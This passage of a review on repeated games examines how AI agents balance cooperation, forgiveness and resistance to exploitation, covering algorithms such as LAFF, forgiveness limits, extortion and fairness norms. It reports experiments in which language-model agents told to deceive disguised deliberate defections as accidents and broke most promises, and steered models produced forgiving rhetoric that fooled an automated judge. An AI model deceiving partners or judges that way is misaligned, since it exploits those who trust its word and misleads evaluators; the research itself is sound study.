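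ARCTIC's caution also hurt its partners. When it hunted with an ordinary learner, ARCTIC scored 94.31 and the learner scored 78.61, which is 21 points less than the learner would have scored with another ordinary learner. A developer who looked only at ARCTIC's score would have missed most of the pair's combined loss.

### Deterring partners that take too much

As Roman and colleagues acknowledge, ARCTIC does not stop an exploiter from holding the agent just above its guarantee, as in the lopsided arrangement where the agent averages 1.5 and its partner 4. In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari present LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), an algorithm designed to prevent this. LAFF is meant to adapt to many partners without letting any of them gain by bullying it.

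LAFF prepares for three classes of partner. A bounded-memory partner follows a fixed rule that depends only on the last few rounds, as tit-for-tat does. A follower learns the best response to whatever the agent settles on, provided that the result meets the follower's own standard of fairness. An adversarial partner may do anything. LAFF has four ways of playing to match:

- It can follow, learning the best response to the partner by trial and error.
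- It can bully, demanding the most selfish deal that it can enforce.
- It can lead fairly, playing its part of the egalitarian solution and punishing departures from it.
- It can play its maximin strategy, which secures its guarantee.

LAFF tries the methods with the highest target payoffs first and moves on when its average payoff falls clearly short of the current target. While following, it also checks whether it is getting roughly its fair value. If not, it treats the partner as an exploiter and switches to leading fairly. It makes the same switch if it is playing maximin and the partner earns more than a fair share.

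LAFF uses the shortest punishment that makes cheating unprofitable and then returns to the fair solution. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that defects on a cooperator gains 2, then loses 2 in each round of punishment because it gets 1 instead of 3. One round would only cancel the gain, so LAFF punishes for two.

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove two guarantees for LAFF, both of which hold with high probability. The first bounds LAFF's regret, the gap between what it earned and a benchmark for that class of partner. The benchmark is the value of the best response against a bounded-memory partner, the security value against an adversary, the egalitarian share against a follower that insists on fairness, and the bully's share against a follower that accepts anything. Total regret grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power 2/3, so regret per round shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes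 about eight times as many rounds. The second guarantee is that a bounded-memory partner that denies LAFF its fair value cannot average more than its own fair share in the long run, provided that LAFF can enforce the fair solution.

These guarantees don't overlap completely. The regret guarantee excludes the partners that LAFF punishes, because punishing them also lowers LAFF's own payoff. In the game of Chicken, LAFF could secure 0.25 a round by always giving way to a bully, but it keeps playing its half of the fair alternation. In half the rounds it gives way and gets 0.25, and in the other half both drive on and get nothing. LAFF therefore averages 0.125, half its security value, while the bully averages 0.5 instead of the 0.625 it would get by taking turns. LAFF deters bullies by giving up some worst-case safety, so an agent that is hard to exploit in this sense is not safe in Roman and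 colleagues' sense.

The same pattern appeared when DiGiovanni and Tewari ran a tournament of eight algorithms over 11 games. Against an algorithm that always bullies, LAFF averaged 0.55, and a standard learning algorithm that gives in to bullies averaged 0.68. But the bully got only 0.61 from LAFF and 0.85 from the algorithm that gave in. A user who expects to meet only committed bullies would do better with the algorithm that gives in. LAFF makes more sense if other people choose their agents after seeing how the user's agent behaves. In the tournament, none of the other seven algorithms did better against LAFF than LAFF itself did, so two LAFF users would be in equilibrium. A bully paired with a learner that gives in was also an equilibrium.

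LAFF also demands the bully's share from any partner that will accept it, and it averaged 0.90 to its partner's 0.66 against the learner that gives in. It may punish a partner that is sincerely trying to be fair by a different standard. DiGiovanni and Tewari add that their algorithm punishes some partners unnecessarily, since a partner that harms itself as well as LAFF already has no incentive to continue. In three of the 11 games, LAFF's regret against some non-exploitative partners grew in proportion to the number of rounds, even over 200,000 rounds. They suggest this happened because the tests for when to switch methods were hard to tune.

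### Partners that do not wait

Both algorithms use their early rounds for caution or experiment, on the assumption that they can make up for it later. But some well-meaning partners, such as grim trigger, never cooperate again after a defection. An agent that opens with a defection against grim trigger can earn at most 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, or 104 over 100 rounds. It would have earned 300 by cooperating throughout.

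Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, study this problem without any conflict of interest. The agent and its partner want the same thing, but the agent doesn't know how the partner intends to achieve it. Their first example uses these payoffs:

| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
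| **Agent plays top** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent plays bottom** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays left as long as the agent plays top, and switches permanently to safe if the agent ever plays bottom. Another plays right as long as the agent plays bottom, and switches permanently to safe if the agent ever plays top. An agent that knew which partner it faced could average 2. An agent that doesn't know has to guess in the first round, and a wrong guess leaves it with 1 from then on, even after it learns which partner it has. The best it can do is choose top or bottom by a coin toss and keep playing it, which guarantees an expected average of 3/2.

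Grim-trigger partners are an extreme case, and they also cope badly with accidents. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore exclude them and consider only partners they call open-ended. If an agent commits to one fixed strategy with such a partner at any point, whatever has happened before, its long-run average payoff will be the same as if it had played that strategy from the start, so no early mistake does permanent harm.

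Even so, no learning algorithm can succeed with all of these partners. Loftin and Oliehoek prove it with a game in which both players choose one of *N* moves and the agent gets 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. For any learning algorithm and any *N* of at least 3, some open-ended partner holds the agent's average below that of the best fixed strategy by at least

½ × ((*N* − 2)/*N* − *m*)², where *m* is a margin that can be as small as one likes.

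The shortfall is about 0.06 with three moves and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of moves grows.

The proof depends on how long the agent keeps trying a move. If the agent eventually settles on one move, the partner plays at random until the agent has almost certainly settled, and is then ready to match only the move the agent was least likely to choose. If the agent never stops experimenting, the partner predicts how long each trial will last and starts to match the agent's move only after the agent has probably given up on it. One of these two strategies also works against an agent that sometimes settles and sometimes doesn't.

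This result is strong as a claim about guarantees, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary partners. The partner has to know the agent's algorithm and time its cooperation to frustrate the agent, which would be odd for a well-meaning partner. For algorithms that only sometimes settle, the partner may even need a strategy that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

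Learning becomes possible again if the agent can judge any strategy within a fixed trial period, whatever happened earlier. Partners that allow this are called flexible, and algorithms from the early 2000s come with guarantees for them. But the assumption excludes some natural partners, such as those that use fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, which responds to the frequencies of all the agent's past moves. If the agent has played top a thousand times, it must play bottom more than a thousand times before this partner adjusts, so the trial period needed grows with the length of the relationship.

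Loftin and Oliehoek would prefer to assume that partners adapt for a reason. For example, a partner might use a complicated strategy only if it expects to do better with it than with a simple one. Such a partner wouldn't use grim trigger if it were sure that the agent would play top, because grim trigger would earn no more than always playing left and is more complicated. They propose this as a research direction and don't yet have an algorithm with a guarantee.

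Agents that use language have another way to avoid the trade-off, at least where their interests coincide. In the example with top and bottom, a partner could say in the first round which move it expects, and it would have no reason to lie. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that agents learn about a partner's strategy only from its play.

### Regret when the partner reacts

External regret, the usual measure of a learning algorithm, can discourage cooperation. It compares what the agent earned with what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the moves the partner actually made. It doesn't account for how the partner would have reacted to different play.

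Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, gives the example of a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. With the payoffs used here, always cooperating earns 60 points and always defecting earns 24. Yet the defector has no external regret, while the cooperator has a regret of 40, because defecting against the partner's same 20 cooperative moves would have earned 100. Liu and colleagues point out that if both players reduce their external regret per round to zero in this game, they end up defecting.

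Policy regret corrects the comparison by accounting for how the partner would have responded if the agent had played differently. Crandall calls a slightly more general version "disappointment". By this measure, the cooperator has lost nothing and the defector has lost 36 points. However, no algorithm can keep disappointment low with every partner. Crandall describes a partner that cooperates for 100 rounds and then continues only if the agent's first 100 moves matched a secret sequence, which an agent could do only by luck.

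Liu and colleagues study policy regret by comparing the agent with the best strategy in hindsight, where that strategy can change over time and every player can react to the history of play. They prove that an agent cannot in general drive its regret per round to zero unless the comparison strategy changes slowly enough and neither that strategy nor the partner has perfect recall. In their example of why the partner's memory matters, the partner either copies or reverses the agent's first move in round two, then repeats that choice in every later round. The agent cannot know in advance which the partner will do, but its first move determines how the partner plays from then on.

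They therefore assume that memory fades, and the form of this assumption determines how much reciprocity remains possible. Their simplest algorithm has a guarantee only if no history changes the probability of any move by more than a small factor (8/7 for two players). A partner that cooperates 80% of the time after good treatment would still have to cooperate about 77% of the time after a betrayal. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, any drop within this limit takes at most 0.27 points from the betrayer in the next round, while an agent that cooperates gives up at least 1 point. Such a partner therefore gives an agent hardly any reason to cooperate.

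Another of their algorithms allows much stronger reciprocity. It requires the partner to remember only a fixed number of rounds, change its strategy slowly and occasionally make each possible move at random. A tit-for-tat player that sometimes makes a mistake qualifies. The random moves also keep the players from retaliating against each other forever. Liu and colleagues tested the simpler algorithm in the stag hunt, over 10,000 runs from random starting points, and found that it led players to hunt the stag together more often.

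All these guarantees concern the long run, which can mean a very large number of rounds. For the algorithm that allows stronger reciprocity, the number of rounds needed grows with the inverse fourth power of the permitted regret per round, so halving that regret takes about sixteen times as many rounds. Crandall notes that many realistic interactions last no more than tens or hundreds of rounds. A purchasing agent that places one order a month with the same partner would need more than eight years to complete a hundred rounds.

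## How much forgiveness can an agent afford?

In most of the arguments so far, we assumed that agents make the moves they intend and see correctly what their partners did. In practice, agents make mistakes. If firm B's agent promises to release the copper "by the end of the week" and means Sunday, firm A's agent may expect it on Friday and take the delay for a broken promise. Retaliating would punish a partner that meant well, but if A overlooks every delay, B can start to delay on purpose.

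### Tit-for-tat with mistakes

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating when one of them defects by mistake. In the next round, the victim copies the defection, while the other player copies the victim's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round, each getting 5 and 0 in turn, or 2.5 on average. Another mistake ends the alternation and is equally likely to leave them both cooperating or both defecting. Once both are defecting, only a further mistake gets them alternating again. In the long run they spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection, so each averages

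¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

instead of 3. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this long-run average, because each phase then lasts longer but the proportions stay the same.

Language agents can fall into the same pattern. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, play 30 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 10% chance that any move would flip. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated out of step, and by about round 20 they had settled into mutual defection for the rest of the game.

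### The limit on generosity

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability *g*. In a tournament of language models and classical strategies, Singh measured nearly the same quantity, called "forgivingness", which is the share of the opponent's defections that a player answers with cooperation. The larger *g* is, the sooner two players recover from a mistake, but the more a partner can gain by defecting on purpose.

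A partner that defects once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it cooperates again in the next round, it loses 3 points if the agent retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − *g*. A single defection therefore doesn't pay as long as

2 ≤ 3(1 − *g*), which means *g* ≤ 1/3.

Constant defection must not pay either. A partner that always defects gets 5 when the agent forgives and 1 when it doesn't, so the condition is

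5*g* + (1 − *g*) ≤ 3, which means *g* ≤ 1/2.

The limit is therefore 1/3. A more complicated plan doesn't help the partner, because the agent reacts only to the last move. The partner does best by cooperating every round, defecting every round or alternating between the two, and alternating also beats steady cooperation only when *g* is above 1/3.

At the limit, a constant defector averages about 2.33, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and the deviation gain is zero. But the agent averages only 2/3 against it, which is below its guarantee of 1, so the security shortfall is 1/3 of a point per round. A partner that wants the highest payoff has no reason to exploit this agent, but one that defects anyway, out of spite or because of a bug, leaves the agent below its guarantee.

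The next table compares different values of *g*. The last two columns ignore mistakes.

| *g* | Self-play, 1% mistakes | Self-play, 10% mistakes | Agent against a constant defector | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| **0.1** | 2.91 | 2.52 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| **1/3** | 2.97 | 2.74 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| **1** | 2.99 | 2.89 | 0 | 5 |

A little forgiveness brings most of the benefit if mistakes are rare. At an error rate of 1%, forgiving one defection in ten raises the self-play average by 0.66 and creates a shortfall of 0.1. Increasing forgiveness from there to the limit adds only 0.06 to the average and more than triples the shortfall. Whether forgiving even one defection in ten is worthwhile depends on how many of the agent's partners are defectors.

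A forgiving agent can reduce its losses to exploiters by keeping records of each partner's moves. If mistakes affect 1% of moves, five defections in a row are almost certainly deliberate, and the agent can stop forgiving that partner. An exploiter that knows the cut-off can still defect just rarely enough to avoid triggering it, but it gains much less than a constant defector would.

The shorter a relationship is likely to be, the less an agent can forgive without inviting exploitation. If the chance of a further round is *d*, the first condition becomes *g* ≤ 1 − 2/(3*d*), which allows about 0.26 when *d* is 0.9 but only about 0.05 when *d* is 0.7. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told their agents that *d* was 0.7. With 10% of moves also flipping, even plain tit-for-tat can't deter a single defection, which gains 1.9 points immediately and loses about 1.74 later. So an unforgiving agent in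 their experiment wasn't necessarily too harsh.

The limit also depends on the payoffs. It is the smaller of 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* are the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker payoffs.

### Partners and rivals

Generous tit-for-tat is a partner strategy as long as its forgiveness stays below the limit. By Murase and Baek's definition, two copies of a partner strategy average the full reward of 3, and an opponent that pushes the player's average below 3 also averages below 3. In *Study examines how 'partner and rival' strategies can foster or destroy cooperation* (2018), one of the researchers explains that a partner accepts that the other side will sometimes get more. The other side still does best by cooperating fully.

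In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival strategy, which never lets its opponent come out ahead, also has no security shortfall. The two payoffs in any round add up to at least 2, so a player that gets at least half of the total averages at least 1. Generous tit-for-tat isn't a rival strategy, since it averages 0.67 against a constant defector, which averages 2.33.

Some rivals not only protect themselves but also gain more than their opponents, as do the extortionate strategies described earlier, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. The version that takes three times the opponent's gain needs to remember only the previous round. It cooperates with probability 0.692 after mutual cooperation and 0.538 after defecting on a cooperator, and it always defects if the opponent just defected. If the opponent cooperates more, its own payoff rises, but the extortioner's rises by three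 times as much.

Extortion works only against a player it can exploit. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that two extortioners hold each other to no gain. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that less coercive strategies replace extortion in evolving populations, where successful strategies spread. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) identified generous counterparts to extortion, which forgive defectors and still dominate all but the smallest populations.

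### Strategies that are both

If nobody makes mistakes and only the long-run average counts, tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival. Mistakes make the two roles hard to combine, because a partner has to forgive accidental defections and a rival has to punish deliberate ones, but the two look the same. Murase and Baek call strategies that manage both "friendly rivals". They found that none of the 16 deterministic strategies that remember only one round qualifies, but 8 of the 65,536 that remember two rounds do, as do about 7 trillion of those that remember three, or roughly one in 2.6 million.

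One of these, CAPRI, follows five rules:

- It cooperates after mutual cooperation.
- It accepts punishment after defecting by mistake.
- It punishes a partner's defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once.
- It returns to cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
- It defects in all other cases.

When two CAPRI players meet and one defects by mistake, the victim defects once, the player at fault cooperates anyway, and both then return to cooperation. The pair loses 2 points in total. With generous tit-for-tat at its limit, the average loss is 3.

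These strategies exist only under demanding conditions. The proofs cover the case where mistakes become vanishingly rare, although CAPRI also did well in simulations with more frequent mistakes. Future rounds must also count as much as the present one. If the expected number of rounds is finite, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner must never defect first and a rival must never cooperate first, since it may then fall behind and never catch up. In a game with *n* players, a strategy needs a memory of at least *n* rounds.

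CAPRI can also fail with a well-meaning stranger. Suppose it is cooperating with a tit-for-tat player that defects once by mistake. Applying both sets of rules gives this sequence, with C for cooperation and D for defection:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CAPRI** | C | D | C | D | D |
| **Tit-for-tat** | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |

CAPRI is designed to punish a defection once and then return to cooperation, but tit-for-tat answers the punishment with another defection. CAPRI's rules treat this as a new offence, so both keep defecting until CAPRI cooperates by mistake. If both make rare mistakes equally often, they spend about half their time in mutual defection and get an average payoff of about 2, less than the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat players get. A strategy that is both a partner and a rival does well with copies of itself and is safe against opponents,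 but that doesn't ensure cooperative robustness. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, analysed 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that performed well across diverse settings.

### People against extortionate and generous programs

In theory, an extortioner does very well against an opponent that maximizes its own payoff. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested this in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*. Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous, without knowing they were playing a computer. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalysed the data, gives the payoffs as 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents.

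Both extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents but less than the generous programs. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortioners and 67.7% with generous programs, although the financial incentive to cooperate was similar. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing a generous program. Refusing to cooperate punished the extortioner at the student's own expense, since cooperating 10 percentage points less with the strong extortioner cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents.

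In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with 256 students and the two strong programs. They varied the game's length and whether students knew that their opponent was a computer. When students didn't know, the generous program still earned more than the extortionate one over 60 rounds, and even more clearly over 500. When they did know, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds, but the extortionate one earned more over 500.

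The table gives average payoffs per round for the strong programs on the 5, 3, 1, 0 scale. The students' averages are calculated from their total earnings in the first experiment and from the ratio each program enforces in the second.

| | Program | Student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortion, 60 rounds, students not told (Hilbe and colleagues)** | 1.92 | 1.28 | 3.20 |
| **Generosity, 60 rounds, students not told (Hilbe and colleagues)** | 2.37 | 2.80 | 5.17 |
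| **Extortion, 500 rounds, students told (Wang and colleagues)** | 2.94 | 1.65 | 4.59 |
| **Generosity, 500 rounds, students told (Wang and colleagues)** | 2.26 | 2.75 | 5.02 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from another person. If so, extortion may be more profitable for language agents that disclose that they are machines than for human negotiators, though few business relationships last 500 rounds. Even where extortion won, the pair earned less in total than with generosity. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion between people succeeded only in games where it can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempts ended in a breakdown of cooperation.

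### Apologies, excuses and checks

An ambiguous message or a misread delivery date has the same effect on a language agent as a flipped move. But language agents can also explain themselves. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues let their agents exchange messages, agents with no special instructions became more forgiving. Their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. Their messages were mostly honest, and they broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate.

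Agents instructed to deceive used the same channel to pass off deliberate defections as accidents, and they broke 84% of their promises. In the two-player game, their partners stopped cooperating and both sides did badly. Lying helped the deceiver in a four-agent game where each agent could either harvest a shared resource or clean up the waste. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the earnings of each benevolent agent fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The benevolent agents could not withhold the benefits of cleaning from the deceiver alone.

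An exploiter can also make an excuse that takes no effort, so the limit on *g* applies to deliberate defections that come with a good excuse. Checking excuses can separate these defections from honest mistakes. Suppose firm A's agent looks up the carrier's records after a late delivery and forgives the delay unless they contradict B's explanation. If the records expose a false explanation with probability *v*, the agent forgives a lying partner with probability 1 − *v*. Since the limit is 1/3, B no longer gains by lying once *v* reaches 2/3. The agent can still forgive every honest mistake, as long as the check never rejects a true explanation.

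Apologies are a less dependable guide. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) paired each of four commercial models with a copy of itself. Each agent learned how the previous round had gone, could apologise, and then chose its next move. After defecting on a cooperator, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised, and then cooperated 96% and 99% of the time, respectively. Mistral Large 3 also apologised, but then cooperated only 48% of the time. It often apologised even when it had cooperated and its partner had defected, and then usually defected itself.

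GPT-5.5's partners cooperated after 66% of honest apologies, and Gemini's after 46%. These figures combine three versions of the game, in which the limit on *g* ranges from 0 to 3/4, so they don't show whether the partners forgave too little.

Offering to take over part of the victim's penalty didn't always lead to mutual cooperation either. After one-sided defections, all 37 apologies with this compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini led to mutual cooperation, but only 3 of 14 from Claude Opus 4.8 did. Without compensation, 9 of Claude's 16 apologies did. The models chose when to compensate, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of compensation.

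Forgiving language can also mislead researchers. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), adjusting a model's internal activations along a "forgiveness" direction sometimes produced rhetoric that persuaded an automated judge but hardly changed how the model played. Researchers therefore have to estimate *g* from the agent's moves.

### Punishment in proportion

So far, the agent could only forgive a defection or retaliate in full. A purchasing agent has more options. If B delivers one pallet too few, A can hold back one pallet instead of cancelling the exchange. A small breach brings B only a small gain, so a small penalty can deter it, and the penalty does little harm if the breach was an accident.

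In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained small reinforcement-learning agents, not language models, to punish in this way. Each agent first learns which of the other players' actions reduce its own reward most. It then fines players for those actions, with larger fines for more harmful ones, and gives up some of its own reward for each fine. In a version of the stag hunt, the agents imposed the full fine for the most harmful way of leaving the hunt, 54% of it for a milder one and 36% for the mildest. An agent also fines a player less often if earlier fines haven't reduced that player's defections.

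The agents had to recognize defections correctly. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained detector with a random one, the total reward in a coin-collecting game fell from 24.6 to almost zero. Removing the rule that reduces futile fines made almost no difference when the agents trained together, because they had learned not to defect. But against programs that always defected, agents without the rule kept losing reward on fines that changed nothing.

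An exploiter can also take advantage of that rule, because the agent fines it less and less often if it keeps defecting through the early fines. The agent can stop trading with such a partner in a two-party deal, but it may be unable to exclude one from a resource that a group shares.

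## What happens when well-meaning partners disagree about what is fair?

Many negotiations, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, have no single move that is clearly the cooperative one, because several deals would benefit both sides and each side prefers a different one. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem, meaning a game with several Pareto-efficient equilibria in which the players disagree over which is best. Mukobi and colleagues prove that a small version of their Diplomacy benchmark contains a bargaining problem. Two players border the same neutral province, either can take it in an efficient equilibrium, and each prefers the equilibrium in which it gets the province.

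The copper and aluminium order never posed this problem. The two firms were mirror images of each other, so the deal worth 30 to each had the highest sum, the highest product and the highest minimum. Suppose instead that the firms get a discount only if their agents name the same supplier. The first supplier would save firm A 4 and firm B 1, and the second would save each firm 2:

| | B names the first supplier | B names the second supplier |
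|---|---|---|
| **A names the first supplier** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A names the second supplier** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs come from Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. The first supplier gives the higher sum (5 against 4) and the second gives the higher minimum (2 against 1). The product is 4 for both, but choosing by a coin toss that both agents can see gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5. Three reasonable welfare functions therefore lead to three different choices. If A's agent insists on maximising the sum and B's agent on maximising the minimum, both firms get nothing, although neither agent has lied or broken a promise. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

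They require a welfare function to be impartial, meaning that its score stays the same if the two players swap payoffs. If the suppliers offered (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial rule would recommend the coin toss. Impartiality also rules out some demands. If the choice were between (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would favour the second outcome, which has a lower sum, a lower minimum and more inequality. In the supplier game, though, each outcome is favoured by at least one impartial rule.

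Agents can learn different norms even if nobody chose those norms. Stastny and colleagues trained agents with LOLA, a method that has no explicit welfare function and in which each learner anticipates how the other will learn. Agents from separate training runs cooperated with each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But in the repeated supplier game, different runs settled on different suppliers, so agents that did well with partners from their own run often failed with partners from other runs.

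### Tit-for-tat with a welfare function

In a complicated environment, tit-for-tat first needs a definition of cooperation. Stastny and colleagues adapted an earlier algorithm that derives this definition from a welfare function. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximizes the welfare function and a punishment policy that minimizes the partner's reward. It then compares the partner's actions with those the cooperative policy would have taken, and tallies how much the partner has gained by deviating. When the tally gets too high, the agent switches to the punishment policy for long enough to cancel the gain.

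An agent like this can fail in two ways with a partner that follows another norm. In the supplier game, a partner that names the other supplier gains nothing, so the agent doesn't count it as a defector. The agent keeps naming its own supplier, and both get nothing. In other games the partner does gain, so the agent punishes it for following a different idea of fairness.

The second failure occurred in an asymmetric coin game, in which two agents move around a grid and collect coins. They can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one agent gains more from it than the other. Each agent can also collect "disagreement coins" of its own colour by itself. Their total reward is highest if they always take the cooperation coins. Under an inequality-averse welfare function, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards, the agent that gains less can occasionally take a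 disagreement coin.

To deal with both failures, Stastny and colleagues built a norm-adaptive agent, which accepts a set of welfare functions instead of just one. If its partner seems to be following another function in the set, the agent draws again from the set. It punishes only if no other function in the set explains what the partner did. The table gives cross-play scores in the coin game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two welfare functions.

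| | Partner: sum only | Partner: inequality-averse only | Partner: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent: sum only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Agent: inequality-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Agent: either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When at least one side was adaptive, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. But only one of the two rigid mismatches went badly. The reverse mismatch scored 0.92, better than two agents that both followed the sum. This would make sense if the row agent gains more from cooperation coins. A row agent that cares only about the sum would then treat the partner's occasional disagreement coin as defection. An inequality-averse row agent would tolerate those coins, but a partner that follows the sum doesn't take them, so the two would rarely conflict because each follows the norm that favors the other.

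Nearly all the benefit of adaptiveness therefore came from improving one bad pairing, which scored 0.91 when the row agent adapted but only 0.69 when the partner did. The scores also don't show which side conceded, since a pair can score close to 1 even if the same side concedes every time.

### The limit on agents that stay in equilibrium

Stastny and colleagues argue that some of the conflict would remain however well an agent recognized other norms. Suppose A's agent uses a policy from an equilibrium at the first supplier, and B's agent uses one from an equilibrium at the second. A gets 2 in B's equilibrium, so by the definition of an equilibrium, A can't get more than 2 against B's policy, whatever policy A uses. Likewise, B gets 1 in A's equilibrium, so B can't get more than 1 against A's policy. Together, the two agents can get at most (2, 1).

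In general, let (*s*₁, *t*₁) be an equilibrium for the agent's norm and (*s*₂, *t*₂) an equilibrium for the partner's. With *u* for the agent's payoff and *w* for the partner's,

*u*(*s*₁, *t*₂) ≤ *u*(*s*₂, *t*₂) and *w*(*s*₁, *t*₂) ≤ *w*(*s*₁, *t*₁).

Each side can get at most what it would get under the other side's norm. If each follows the norm that favours it, this is the lower of its two equilibrium payoffs. Stastny and colleagues say the limit is the lower payoff for any pair of norms, which is too broad. Suppose A's agent follows the minimum, so it starts with the second supplier, and afterwards copies B's last choice. B's agent follows the sum and always names the first supplier. Each policy is part of an equilibrium for its norm, but A misses only one discount and then gets 4 every time.

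Even (2, 1) is a poor result, because the agents can reach it only by wasting a third of their orders, for example by using each supplier for a third and failing to agree on the rest. They may also do much worse. Stastny and colleagues prove, for a class of repeated games, that some equilibrium policies treat following the other norm as a violation and punish it forever. In the supplier game, A's harshest fixed choice against B is to keep naming the first supplier, so B could not tell permanent punishment from stubbornness.

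Cooperative robustness is the ability to reach good joint outcomes with many kinds of well-meaning partner, including those with other norms. To be more robust in this sense, A's agent has to give a partner that insists on the second supplier a payoff above 1. But then a partner that would have accepted the first supplier, and a payoff of 1, can do better by insisting too. If A gives way completely, B's deviation gain is 1 and A loses 2. If A offers the coin toss, B's deviation gain is 0.5 and A loses 1. Any payoff above 1 that A gives B is also B's reward for holding out, so the theorem's trade-off is exact in this game.

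For the firms, choosing how adaptive to make their agents is itself a game. If two adaptive agents end up with each supplier half the time, the payoffs are as follows, leaving out the first few rounds:

| | B's agent insists on the minimum | B's agent adapts |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent insists on the sum** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A's agent adapts** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

The firms are now in the same position as the two drivers in Chicken. In two of the equilibria, one firm always gives way. In a third, each firm insists with probability 1/3, so one pairing in nine breaks down permanently.

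Firms can also choose something in between. Suppose that after every mismatch each agent draws a new norm at random. If both are equally likely to draw either norm, they lose one round on average before they agree. If A's agent instead draws the sum 90% of the time and B's still draws evenly, they agree just as quickly, but A gets its preferred supplier in nine cases out of ten. A then averages 3.8 and B 1.1, instead of 3 and 1.5. If both agents favour their own norm 90% of the time, they divide the gains as they did when both drew evenly, but lose between four and five rounds first. Favouring its own norm therefore benefits a firm only if the other firm's agent favours its own less strongly.

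### Is giving way the same as being exploited?

The adaptive agent in this game is safer by one standard measure, the security shortfall, which is how far an agent's payoff falls below the amount it could have guaranteed. A can guarantee 4/3, its security value, by naming the first supplier a third of the time. Against a partner that insists on the second supplier, an agent that gives way gets 2, while one that never gives way gets 0 and so has a shortfall of 4/3. The theorem concerns a different measure, the deviation gain, which depends on the outcome the researcher expects. If the researcher expects the second supplier from the start, a partner that insists on it gains nothing.

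The measure based on a fair share doesn't settle this either, because the two sides disagree about how to define that share. A has lost 2 if the sum defines its fair share and nothing if the minimum does. Baumann observes that even when both agents know all the payoffs, one may see unfair exploitation where the other sees a fair deal.

It seems more useful to ask whether the partner would still apply its norm when the norm hurts it. Suppose the firms trade places from one order to the next, so each is sometimes the one that could save 4. Against an adaptive agent, a partner that sincerely follows the minimum gets 2 in both positions, and so does the agent. A partner that sincerely follows the sum gets 4 when it could save 4 and 1 when it couldn't, while the agent gets 1 and 4, so both average 2.5. An opportunist argues for the sum when it could save 4 and for the minimum when it couldn't,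 so it averages 3 and leaves the agent with 1.5. Only the opportunist takes more than it gives up, so it would be a mistake to call all three partners exploiters.

An agent that remembers its partner's arguments can therefore detect an opportunist once the two have swapped roles. But in many business relationships the parties never swap roles. A buyer's agent may deal with the same seller for years without ever selling.

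### How much protection do impartial norms give?

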